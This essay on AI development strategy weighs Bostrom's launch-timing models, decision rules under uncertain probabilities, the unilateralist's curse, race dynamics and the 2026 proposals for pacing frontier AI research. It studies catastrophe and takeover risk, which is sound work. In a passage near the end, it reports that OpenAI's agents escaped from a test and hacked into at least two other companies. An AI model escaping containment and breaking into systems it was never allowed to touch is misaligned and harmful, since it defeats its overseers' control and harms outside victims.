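Bostrom also models the benefit of testing. The initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven levels from 1% to 99%. Each time research has cut the risk by a fifth, the developers run a test, which fails with a probability equal to the current risk. In one scenario, testing brings the average launch forward from 6.3 years to 4.2, because passed tests show that a long wait is unnecessary. In another, it delays the average launch from 3.9 years to just over 5 and lowers the risk. The expected benefit never exceeds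 4%, partly because the tests are infrequent and can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge would change their plans in response to the results.

The advice to hurry assumes a burst of progress at the end. Gan tests different start times for a 12-month pause in the 18-month final stretch of AI development. If safety research is equally productive throughout and its findings stay useful, the best time to pause is at the beginning, which cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. Pausing at the beginning is still best if research becomes three times as productive by the end. A late pause is clearly better only if productivity triples and half of the early findings also become obsolete. Even then, the best start is around month 9, which lowers the risk to 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate pause.

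In Gan's final stretch, the current model also becomes so dangerous to operate by month 16 that pausing with an ordinary level of safety research adds more risk than it removes. Bostrom's plan requires people to reach the harbour and stop just before that point, but the tests for locating it are still unreliable. If the burst is as large as he assumes, hurrying may be worth the danger for people now alive. If it is modest, pausing early sacrifices little and protects against misjudging where that point is.

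### Objections and replies

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and most of what living people want. Few people would accept a 95% or even a 1% chance of everyone dying for the prospect of living to 1,000. Haggstrom thinks that building superintelligence should require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and calls Bostrom's silence on consent elitist.

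Jan Kulveit made a similar point in the online discussion of the paper, saying that people want their children to be happy and the world to continue, and that counting healthy years leaves this out. Bostrom replied that caring about children favours a later launch but caring about ageing parents favours an earlier one. He accepted that the wish for the world not to end needs a separate analysis, which he had set aside. He also addressed who should decide, comparing the decision to surgery, where a patient can make the final choice and still benefit from someone working out the odds.

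Oliver Habryka argued that the choice of framework determines the answer. Under this framework, any earlier generation should have staked everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the framework as a complete view. He said it might be one of several parts of a reasonable morality, and that philosophers often work out what a single position implies. He also thinks governments act more as if they cared about present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. Habryka responded that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction.

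Habryka is right about this, and it makes a large difference. A commenter reran the model for people willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of later generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, purely self-interested people do best to wait 8 months. People willing to make that sacrifice would wait 11 years, and could still expect to live about 1,000 years more. The risk would by then be about 6%, compared with 19% after 8 months. Bostrom's calculation is sound for the question he asked, and he says that it doesn't imply any particular policy. But it is a poor guide for anyone who cares about later generations, because caring even slightly changes the result so much.

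### Counting future generations

Someone who cares only about whether humanity survives can use Binder's formula directly. The next table assumes that launching now would carry a 20% risk.

| Fall in the risk each year | Best wait for people now alive | For humanity's survival, 1% background risk | For humanity's survival, 0.1% background risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 79 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 8 years | 29 years |
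| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.8 years | 7 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.7 years |

When research is fast, the moral question of how much to value future generations hardly matters, because everyone should wait a few years at most. It matters most when research is slow and the world is otherwise fairly safe. If the background risk is as high as 1% a year and research removes only 1% of the risk from superintelligence each year, even someone who cares about all future generations should launch at once. Part of an apparent disagreement about ethics may therefore be about how dangerous the world is without superintelligence.

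The same choice affects how attractive a slow stepping stone is. Suppose the original stone would delay advanced AI by 30 years. If the delay itself did no harm, the stone would be worth taking whenever the chance that alignment is hard was above 30%. With a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year, the threshold rises to 35%, and at 1% a year it rises to 63%. For people now alive, about half of whom would die during the delay on Bostrom's assumptions, the threshold is above 80%. The case for human intelligence amplification therefore rests mainly on concern for people not yet born.

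A stepping stone that also lengthened lives would be easier to justify. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, with a 95% initial risk, the best pause for people now alive grows from 6 years to 25 if medicine reduces death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds before superintelligence arrives. Smarter medical researchers might develop such treatments sooner, but only if the first of them grew up early enough to help people alive today.

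## How should one choose when the probabilities cannot be trusted?

All the advice so far depends on how someone's probability that alignment is hard compares with a threshold. If that probability is little better than a guess, so is the advice. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases, some of which appear to use no probabilities, but the rules give conflicting advice about stepping stones.

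### Why the probabilities are doubtful

An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting fires in similar houses. Nobody has yet built AI far more capable than people, so there are no cases to count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the problem with an example from the philosopher Adam Elga. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. The evidence doesn't seem to support any exact probability that the next item will be toothpaste.

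Part of the uncertainty about alignment is also logical or philosophical. People might already know enough to deduce whether a training method can produce a trustworthy mind, as one deduces a theorem from axioms. But standard probability theory assumes that people have already worked out everything that follows from what they know. It therefore requires a probability of 0 or 1 for every mathematical statement, which doesn't help someone who hasn't found the proof.

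The same probability can also rest on very different amounts of evidence. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin imagine a woman who can bet on three tennis matches. In the first, she knows the players are evenly matched. In the second, she knows nothing about either player. In the third, she knows one player is much better, but not which one. She should presumably give every player a 50% chance, yet it seems reasonable to bet only on the first match. Alignment is most like the third match, because it may be clearly easy or clearly hard and nobody knows which.

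One response is to use imprecise probabilities, which replace a single number with a range, such as 10% to 60%. A commenter in the online discussion *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* would prefer to start with a single probability and a note on how easily it would change. That is enough to decide whether to look for more evidence, but someone who has to act now, and whose decision changes at 30%, still needs a reason to choose 20% rather than 40%.

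### What a range can settle

The earlier examples gave these chances of success:

| | Easy world | Hard world |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 95% | 5% |
| Original stepping stone, equally safe in both worlds | 82% | 34% |
| Research AI, much less safe if alignment is hard | 92% | 6% |

The overall chance of success then depends on how likely the hard world is:

| Chance that alignment is hard | Direct route | Original stone | Research AI |
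|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86.0% | 77.6% | 83.5% |
| 30% | 68.0% | 67.9% | 66.3% |
| 60% | 41.0% | 53.4% | 40.5% |
| 85% | 18.5% | 41.3% | 18.9% |

For someone whose range is 10% to 60%, expected value doesn't settle whether to pursue the original stone, because the direct route is better by 8 points at one end and the stone is better by 12 at the other. The range does rule out the research AI, which is worse than the direct route throughout.

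If different probabilities in the range favor different options, people need a further rule. Maximality permits an option unless a single alternative is better at every probability in the range. E-admissibility is stricter and permits an option only if it is the best at one or more of those probabilities. On a range of 15% to 85%, which is roughly the defensible one, the rules give different results for the research AI. It beats the original stepping stone at 15% and the direct route at 85%, so maximality permits it. But it is never the best of the three, so E-admissibility excludes it. The stricter rule seems right here, since one of the other two options is better whatever the true probability is.

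Both rules permit the direct route and the original stepping stone, so a government could start on the stepping stone this year and switch to the direct route next year without breaking either rule. The abandoned project may leave it worse off than if it had taken the direct route from the start, however hard alignment is. Elga similarly objects that someone with a wide range of probabilities may refuse two bets, offered one after the other, that together guarantee a profit.

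One reply is that people should choose a whole plan and depart from it only if they learn something new. This works for a person with some self-discipline, but less well for governments, whose leaders change. The philosopher Isaac Levi instead adds two tie-breakers to E-admissibility. Among the permitted options, people should prefer those that keep the most choices open and, if several remain, those whose worst outcome is least bad. Both tie-breakers favour the original stepping stone over the direct route, because people who have built the stepping stone can still decide whether to build advanced AI.

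### Judging by the worst case

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. If the only outcomes are success and catastrophe, its simplest form cannot rank the options, because every option could end in catastrophe. A more useful version compares each option's lowest chance of success. All three options do worst in the hard world, where the original stone has a 34% chance, the research AI 6% and the direct route 5%. This version favours either stone over the direct route.

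The usual objection to maximin is that it ignores everything except the worst case. Choosing the research AI over the direct route gives up three points in the easy world to gain one in the hard world, which would be foolish if the hard world had only a 1% chance of being real.

Supporters can reply that the worst case should be the worst that the evidence allows. Someone who is sure that the chance of the hard world is at most 60% would compare the options at 60%. They would still choose the original stone but would narrowly prefer the direct route over the research AI. This repair is sensible, but it makes the upper limit of the range matter as much as any single probability did before.

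A less extreme rule takes a weighted average of the result at a person's best estimate and the result at the worst end of their range. The more they trust the estimate, the more weight they give it. Suppose their best estimate is 20% and their upper limit is 60%. On the best estimate alone, they should go directly, but under this rule they should do so only if they give that estimate at least 75% of the weight.

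### Keeping regret small

Minimax regret measures how far each option falls short of the best one available in the same world. This shortfall is the option's regret, and the rule selects the option whose largest regret is smallest. Between the direct route and the original stone, the largest regret is 29 points for the direct route, if alignment is hard, and 13 points for the stone, if alignment is easy, so the rule selects the stone. Between the direct route and the research AI, the largest regret is 1 point for the direct route and 3 for the research AI, so the rule selects the direct route.

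The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes a case from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson that closely resembles the choice about a stepping stone. A lake seems to be dying, and officials could add a chemical that would harm animals that drink the water. Scientists disagree about whether the chemical will save the lake, the lake will recover without it, or the lake will die even with it. Hansson counts the lake's death as a loss of 12 and the harm to animals as a loss of 5. Minimax regret favours treatment, because treating needlessly causes an avoidable loss of 5, while not treating when the chemical would have worked causes an avoidable loss of 7. Maximin favours doing nothing, because treatment could leave both a dead lake and harmed animals.

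The three opinions match the hard, easy and near-impossible worlds. Maximin would rule out a stepping stone that did some harm of its own and didn't help at all in the near-impossible world, however much it helped in the hard world. Anyone using maximin therefore has to decide whether the near-impossible world is realistic enough to count. Minimax regret depends less on that decision, because no choice leaves much to regret in a world where every option fails.

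However, minimax regret can rank two options differently when a third becomes available. If the original stepping stone, brain emulation, is also available, it is the best option in the hard world, with a 34% chance of success. The largest regret is then 28 percentage points for the research AI and 29 for the direct route, so the research AI now ranks above the direct route, although neither has changed. Defenders can reply that people should judge a choice partly by what else they could have had. That is plausible for a disappointed gambler, but it's hard to see why the availability of brain emulation should make a research AI better than the direct route.

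Minimax regret also relies on probabilities more than it seems to. With two options and two worlds, it always gives the same answer as assuming that each world has a 50% chance. Some philosophers would make that assumption openly. Greg Bognar argues that treating unknown possibilities as equally likely, then maximising expected value, gives the same advice as a careful precautionary principle wherever that principle applies. Hansson calls this sort of reasoning the "tuxedo fallacy", because it treats the real world like a casino with known odds. Assuming equal probabilities also gives different answers depending on how people divide up the possibilities. Someone who listed three kinds of easy world and one hard one would give the hard world a 25% chance, and would go directly instead of pursuing the original stepping stone.

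### Does risk aversion favour the stepping stone?

Someone might accept the probabilities but dislike gambling when so much is at stake. Expected utility, the standard theory, multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. In her alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, people can give extra weight to the worse outcomes. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, explains the calculation as a series of steps up from the worst outcome. For three outcomes worth u₁, u₂ and u₃, from worst to best, the value of an option is

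u₁ + r(p₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃) × (u₃ − u₂),

where p₂ is the chance of getting at least the middle outcome and p₃ is the chance of getting the best one. The function r describes the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might have r(p) = p², so that an improvement with a 50% chance counts as though it had a 25% chance.

In Buchak's example, a man can keep a dull but stable job with a utility of 4, or join a start-up whose possible outcomes range in utility from 1 to 7. The start-up's expected utility is 4.01, so expected utility theory slightly favours it. With the risk function r(p) = p², the start-up's value falls to 3.10, so he should keep the job.

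Although a stepping stone adds a new danger, risk aversion does not change the choice between it and the direct route, because neither offers anything like the stable job. If the only outcomes are catastrophe, worth 0, and success, worth 1, the formula reduces to r(P), where P is the overall chance of success. Since r never falls as P rises, a higher chance of success never makes an option worse. At even odds between the two worlds, the direct route has a 50% chance of success and the original stone 58%. A cautious person values these chances at 0.25 and 0.34, and so still prefers the stone. The threshold also stays at 30%.

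Critics of Buchak's theory say it can lead people to make plans they later want to abandon, or even to refuse free information. Buchak replies that none of the arguments for expected utility shows that it is the only rational way to choose. If there are only two outcomes and people can agree on the probabilities, the choice of a stepping stone doesn't depend on who is right.

### Outcomes between success and extinction

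The dispute matters once there are more than two outcomes. An emulation that repeatedly altered its own mind might lose some human values and keep others. The resulting world could be much worse than people hope for but much better than extinction.

Suppose such a flawed world is worth 0.4, on a scale where extinction is 0 and full success is 1. An emulation programme has a 30% chance of full success, a 45% chance of a flawed world and a 25% chance of extinction. The direct route has equal chances of full success and extinction. The expected values are 0.48 for emulation and 0.50 for the direct route, so a risk-neutral person would choose the direct route. With r(p) = p², the values are 0.28 and 0.25, so a cautious person would choose emulation. Risk aversion favours the stepping stone here because emulation makes extinction less likely, even though it also makes full success less likely.

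Outcomes worse than extinction can reverse this. Human minds are capable of malice, so an emulation might use its power to make others suffer. Suppose the original stepping stone keeps its 58% chance of success, but some of its failures lead to a world as bad as success is good, worth −1. A risk-neutral person would still prefer it to the direct route, which has a 50% chance of success, as long as the chance of that world was below about 8%. The cautious person would prefer it only if that chance was below about 4.5%.

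The direct route could lead to such worlds too. MichaelStJules (2021) asks in an online discussion, *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks more than it increases them*, whether safety work might make astronomical suffering more likely. An AI with random goals would probably kill everyone and have no interest in creating minds that suffer. An AI that almost shared human values might care about minds but get something important wrong. In the extreme case, a reversed sign could turn an AI meant to minimise suffering into one that maximises it.

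A researcher posting as steve2152 replies by comparing AI development to throwing darts. The bullseye is a good future, parts of the board are worse than nothing, and missing the board scores zero. If developers would otherwise miss the board, slightly better aim could do harm. But the researcher expects them to hit it anyway, because every developer wants AI to do roughly what they intend, and in that case better aim helps. MichaelStJules isn't convinced, because an AI closer to human values might create far more minds, and so more that could suffer. If MichaelStJules is right, a stepping stone that turned total failures into near misses could make things worse. For people who fear this, how a stepping stone would fail matters as well as how often.

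### When caution seems to favour extinction

Enough aversion to terrible futures can make early human extinction preferable to survival. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, supposes humanity has a one in 100,000 chance of a billion-year happy future and a one in ten million chance of an equally long miserable one. Expected utility favours survival, because the happy future is a hundred times as likely. But with the risk-averse weighting r(p) = p², the weight of the happy future falls to one in ten billion, while the weight of the miserable one doubles to one in five million. Someone that cautious would prefer humanity to end early. Pettigrew doesn't endorse this conclusion, and leaves open whether the fault lies in the moral assumptions behind the calculation.

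Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reply that even a very cautious person has better options than extinction. For any given reduction in the chance of a miserable future, it is better to replace that future with a happy or mediocre one. They also argue that trying to hasten extinction could make misery more likely, since the realistic methods include war and environmental collapse. Their reply applies equally to a stepping stone. Someone worried about cruel emulations should look for ways to prevent them, such as limits on who can run copies, before treating the direct route, with its risk of quick extinction, as the safer gamble.

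Another question is whose attitude to risk should count. Buchak suggests that people should be cautious when choosing for others whose attitudes to risk they do not know. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen 2022) examines the claim that this requires caution in choices that mainly affect future people. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh object that such choices also affect who will exist and what attitudes they will have. This is a particular problem for emulation and enhancement. A programme that copied only people who enjoy taking risks would create a population that approved of the gamble, but their approval would not be a reason to take it.

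### Would a precautionary principle forbid the stone?

Precautionary principles are attempts to turn "better safe than sorry" into a rule. Under the mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments should not use scientific uncertainty as an excuse to postpone cost-effective protection against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. Applied to AI, this would prevent a government from ignoring the danger just because nobody has proved that alignment is hard. But it wouldn't forbid either route, and supporters of a stepping-stone technology could even describe that technology as the protection.

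*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) explains that stronger versions of the principle put the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. Nobody could currently show that either route is safe, so these versions would forbid both. The most extreme ones would also forbid holding off, because other dangers continue in the meantime. Sunstein's main objection to strong versions is that they paralyse people in this way. Defenders usually answer that a sensible principle applies only to severe dangers, and that action and inaction are rarely equally dangerous. That answer is good for asbestos but much weaker here, because every option carries some risk of the same severe harm.

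The philosopher Daniel Steel proposes a test of consistency, which is that a version of the precautionary principle must not forbid the precaution it recommends. Suppose the chance that alignment is hard could be as high as 60%. The risk of catastrophe could then reach 59% by the direct route and 47% with the original stone. If a government rules out anything that might carry more than a 10% risk of catastrophe, it rules out both options, so it can't recommend the stone as the precaution. A limit of 50% would pass Steel's test, because it would permit the stone and forbid the direct route, but few people would call a 47% risk of catastrophe precautionary.

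The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a narrower principle. It tells people to use maximin, but only under four conditions, which he adapts from John Rawls:

- People can't know the probabilities, or their estimates are very insecure.
- They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin would guarantee.
- The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The dangers are realistic.

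The last condition is the least controversial, and Hopster notes that scholars of precaution seem to agree on it. Alignment plausibly meets this condition, and it also meets the ones about insecure probabilities and unacceptable outcomes.

Gardiner's argument requires the guaranteed minimum to be acceptable, and the stepping stone fails this condition because its worst outcome is extinction. In his everyday example of buying insurance, the worst that can happen to the buyer is losing the premium. So Gardiner's principle doesn't justify using maximin to choose the stepping stone over the direct route, even though maximin favours it.

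The principle suits holding off on both routes better, if people can enforce a pause and other dangers stay low. The guaranteed minimum would then be roughly life as it is now. The dispute over Bostrom's analysis is also about whether people care little about gains above that minimum.

Some philosophers doubt that the principle can deal with such cases at all. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that the practices navigators use to stay safe match people's intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's single rule. Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, make a more damaging objection. A rule against risking catastrophe works as a shortcut if the precaution is safe and requires little sacrifice. If the precaution could itself be catastrophic, people have to compare the risks. They are writing about replacing the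 world's energy systems, but their objection is even stronger for a technology that people would pursue knowing it might kill everyone.

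## What changes when several groups can each decide?

Every decision rule so far assumes that one actor chooses for everyone. In practice, several companies and governments could each start a stepping-stone project or go straight to advanced AI, and any one of them could commit the world to its choice. A group that waits may also lose its lead to one that doesn't.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose a project would do more harm than good, and each of five independent groups has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it good. The chance that all five get it right is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 67%. This can happen even if no group is selfish or biased towards action, because the decision falls to whichever group most overestimates the project's value. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named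 this problem after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth.

In one model, each group's estimate is the project's true value plus a random error. If the true value is one standard deviation of that error below zero, a single group has a 16% chance of thinking the project is good. With four groups, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%.

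Suppose a correct reading of the evidence gives a 25% chance that alignment is hard, just below the 30% at which the original stepping stone is worth building. A few groups will still estimate 40% and start work on the stone, while others estimate 10% and build advanced AI directly. The world could then bear the stone's risk without getting its benefit, because the most pessimistic group builds the stone and the most optimistic one doesn't wait for it.

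The unilateralist's curse is worse when more groups could act alone. A human emulation would probably cost tens of billions of dollars, so few groups could attempt one, though a single laboratory could publish a dangerous finding along the way. Many more groups could attempt embryo selection, which needs only a clinic and a country that permits it.

A pause has the opposite problem, because any one group can end it. If five companies all have to hold back, and each has an independent 20% chance of deciding in a given year that the pause is a mistake, the pause has a 33% chance of lasting the year. Bostrom and his co-authors compare such cases to the United Nations Security Council, where any of five countries can veto a resolution.

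### Remedies, and what they cost

Sharing evidence and reasoning helps if the groups disagree because they know different things, but people who have read the same arguments about alignment still disagree. With some dangerous discoveries, the groups disagree about whether to share the evidence in the first place.

A group can also correct for the curse by itself, by estimating the project's value on the assumption that every other group able to do it has decided not to. Bostrom and colleagues give an example in which projects vary in value about as much as the groups' errors do. A lone group should act on any positive estimate, but if there are four groups, each should act only if its estimate is at least one standard deviation of the error above zero. Someone who puts the chance that alignment is hard at 35% expects the original stone to improve the odds by two percentage points. That estimate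 could easily be wrong by more than two points, so they shouldn't start the project while equally well-informed groups decline to.

The last remedy is to let someone else decide, such as a legislature or a majority of the groups. Groups can still disagree, as long as they comply with the decision. In the example with five groups, a majority would wrongly approve the harmful project only 6% of the time. Biologists set a precedent in 1974, when a large group of American microbiologists stopped working on recombinant DNA until they could discuss the dangers together. They agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference the following February.

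The 6% figure assumes that the companies' errors are independent. AI companies read the same research and hire one another's staff, and if they all made the same mistakes, a vote would be no more reliable than one company's judgment. The result also depends on who votes. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act leaves out anyone who never acquired the ability because they thought the project was a bad idea. A vote among AI companies would leave out everyone who refuses to build advanced AI because they think it is too dangerous.

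Deferring to others can block good projects too. Suppose a project is good and each of the five groups independently has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it bad. If the groups need unanimous agreement, they block it 67% of the time. A majority vote blocks it 6% of the time, and if any group may go ahead alone, the project almost always happens.

History seems to favour people who acted unilaterally. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, though his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasises their admission that the historical record doesn't clearly support deference. But Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past generations may have been too obedient for other reasons,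 so that some unilateral action brought them closer to the right level of obedience.

A good historical record can't show that unilateral decisions about the most dangerous projects are safe, because nobody would be around to record one that killed everyone. Deference therefore makes most sense for irreversible steps, such as running emulations that can copy themselves, and much less sense for research that people can stop.

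### "Someone will build it anyway"

A company that expects a rival to build advanced AI compares its own AI with the rival's, rather than with a world without advanced AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a version of this argument in September when he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building the technology deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers" (Amodei, 2026).

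Bostrom's technological completion conjecture gives the company's argument some support. *How high do you think state risks are at the moment?*, a reading-group guide to his 2014 book, summarises the conjecture as the claim that people will eventually develop all the basic technological capabilities. But "eventually" could mean in a century, and the company's argument depends on a rival building advanced AI soon.

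Suppose the chance of success is 50% if the company builds advanced AI, 40% if a rival does, and 90% if nobody does for a long time. By building it first, the company raises the chance by ten percentage points if the rival would otherwise have built it, but lowers it by 40 points if the rival would have held back. The company should therefore go ahead only if it is more than 80% sure that the rival otherwise would. If the company is no safer than its rival, going ahead never improves the chance of success, even when the rival is certain to build it.

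People have misjudged their rivals before. Bostrom and colleagues describe Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could cause an enormous explosion. He at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he changed his mind because he thought Germany was likely to build a bomb, and he set off the British bomb project by confiding in colleagues. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

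Whether the argument favours a stepping stone depends on who is choosing. In the worked example, where alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, the original stone gives a 58% chance of success and the direct route gives 50%. Suppose a rival's direct route gives only 40%. A charity that can't build advanced AI itself should compare the stone with that 40%, so a stone that arrives in time raises the chance of success by 18 percentage points. Even a small chance of finishing in time is worth having if an unfinished project does no harm. A leading AI company that dropped its own AI to work on the stone would give up a 50% chance of success, so it would need about a 55% chance of finishing before the rival for the switch to improve the odds.

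The same belief about rivals therefore makes a stepping-stone technology more attractive to outsiders and less attractive to the leaders, unless the leaders can pursue it without falling behind. Only AI that does alignment research clearly meets that condition. In every case, the technology must also improve what rivals do. For example, emulated researchers at one company would achieve little if other companies didn't use the alignment methods they produced.

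People could make the same argument about the stepping-stone technology itself and say that somebody will emulate a human brain anyway. The argument is far less convincing there, because so few people are working on emulation.

### Planning around other people's mistakes

Bostrom's book describes how this style of reasoning can go wrong. Imagine a very dangerous technology, X:

1. People need a long time to prepare for X.
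2. They won't start preparing until they take X seriously.
3. They won't take X seriously until a large project to build it is under way.
4. The earlier that project starts, the longer it will take, because the supporting technology is less advanced.
5. So an early start gives people more time to prepare, and the project should begin immediately.

This reasoning turns the danger of X, at first a reason to go slowly, into a reason to start at once. Bostrom calls this second-guessing. Someone who reasons this way treats everyone else's foolishness as fixed and plans around it. Bostrom thinks there may be a moral case for less second-guessing.

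The argument that "someone will build it anyway" has the same weakness. People can nearly always conceive of a rival, so they can use the argument to justify almost any dangerous project, including stepping stones. If two companies rely on it, each one's main evidence that someone else will build the technology is the other's work, and both may be building something that neither would have built alone. A supporter of emulation could also use it to justify publishing the brain's learning methods early, on the grounds that somebody less careful will find them later.

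The argument is sometimes right, because today's AI companies do have rivals. One way to test it is to ask whether a company would stop if all its rivals agreed to stop too. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz asks Amodei whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included every relevant party. A company that would stop should be working hard for such an agreement, and if it would carry on, rivals were never its main reason for continuing. Amodei does give other reasons, the benefits of AI and a belief that people can build it safely, and those need to be defended separately.

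### How a race uses up the time

The unilateralist's curse can arise even when all the groups want the same thing. Groups that agree about the danger can still end up in a race because each wants to win, and voting does little to solve that problem unless somebody can enforce the result.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses how much care to take, from 0 (certain disaster if it wins) to 1 (no risk). Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus care wins. The teams also feel some enmity, e, toward each other. At e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1, it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

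If two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can afford to take care only up to

lead / e.

Lowering the enmity between teams does as much good as lengthening the leader's lead. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader sets its level of care at 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If it took any more care, the other team could win by taking less. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can raise its care to 0.4, because the other team would now rather accept a fairly safe defeat than win recklessly. If enmity is 0.2 or lower, the leader can be completely safe.

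More teams can make disaster more likely, especially when taking risks matters more than skill for getting ahead. More information can also make it more likely, because a team that knows exactly how close its rival is can cut its precautions to match. Nobody can enforce a slowdown without inspection, but putting outside inspectors inside AI companies could give rivals this information. Inspectors could reduce the problem by reporting whether a company is following the rules without revealing how advanced its models are.

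A stepping stone takes time, so the leader in a race can complete one and stay ahead only if it takes less time than the lead. In Salamon's example, the leading project had four years. According to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*, Amodei in November described a six-week delay as "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. No company can complete an emulation programme in a few months.

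People could race to build a stepping stone too. The reference entry *AI race* points out that the model fits any technology where the first team to finish gets most of the benefit and teams can go faster by being less careful. Two rival emulation projects, for example, might both skip the long observation needed to learn whether an emulated mind is stable.

### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. They wanted the ability to slow down if necessary, rather than a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking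 Machines, hoped the statement would create common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate, and wanted them to start designing ways to do so before the government got involved.

One company can stop briefly by itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused its own model training after its agents escaped from a test and hacked into at least two other companies. A longer stop is harder because rival companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced.

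Amodei's September essay proposed outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI expressed support. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto, 2026) reports that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook".

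At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a possible American law. Its most relevant provision is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a much more capable new model to make future models more capable. A government agency could extend the wait. Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) collects reactions to the plan and notes that 11 weeks after Amodei's first essay there were still no new laws. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. Sacks has a point about the cost of audits, but the waiting period would apply only to major advances at the frontier, which few small companies make.

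Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project objects that the plan is too weak. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland estimates that a 60–90 day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and delay AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Both estimates are uncertain and rest on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Both delays are shorter than the extra year or two that, according to Amodei's September essay, could greatly reduce the risk.

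Lifland thinks many years are necessary, which is longer than the American lead over China, so the United States would probably need China's agreement. The recommended plan is to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. This seems a better response to rivals than ruling out a pause in advance, because it tests whether the rival would really go ahead. The United States would give up part of its lead, which Mowshowitz believes to be larger than Amodei does.

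### Which stepping stones would fit?

AI that does alignment research is the only candidate that could achieve much in a wait of 60 to 90 days. In that time, researchers could run at least two dozen experiments like the trial with Sonnet 5, one after another. Like Anthropic's own 14-day rule, the wait would bar the new model from capabilities research but still allow its use in safety research. But in the earlier example of AI that speeds up capabilities research more than alignment research, dangerous AI arrives eight months before alignment is solved. A delay of two to five months would not close that gap, but a delay of a year would.

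Emulation needs a moratorium that begins after human-level AI exists and lasts at least a year. If governments stopped AI development today, emulation researchers would have only current AI to help them and could need decades. Even a ten-year slowdown would be too short for human intelligence amplification.

The longer a stepping stone takes, the more chances somebody has to break the agreement. Suppose a pause depends on five parties, and any of them can end it by leaving:

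| Stepping stone | Time needed | Chance the pause lasts, if each party has a 1% chance of leaving each year | If each has a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first round of AI alignment research | 3 months | 99% | 94% |
| Emulation, once human-level AI can help | 1 year | 95% | 77% |
| Human intelligence amplification | 30 years | 22% | Less than 0.1% |

A voluntary agreement between companies might be enough for the first of these. Emulation would need a law in every country with a leading AI company, and enhancement would need an international agreement that outlasted several changes of government in each of those countries. Someone who thinks alignment is too hard for today's researchers, and who prefers enhanced people to a research AI, should therefore put most of their effort into the international agreement first.
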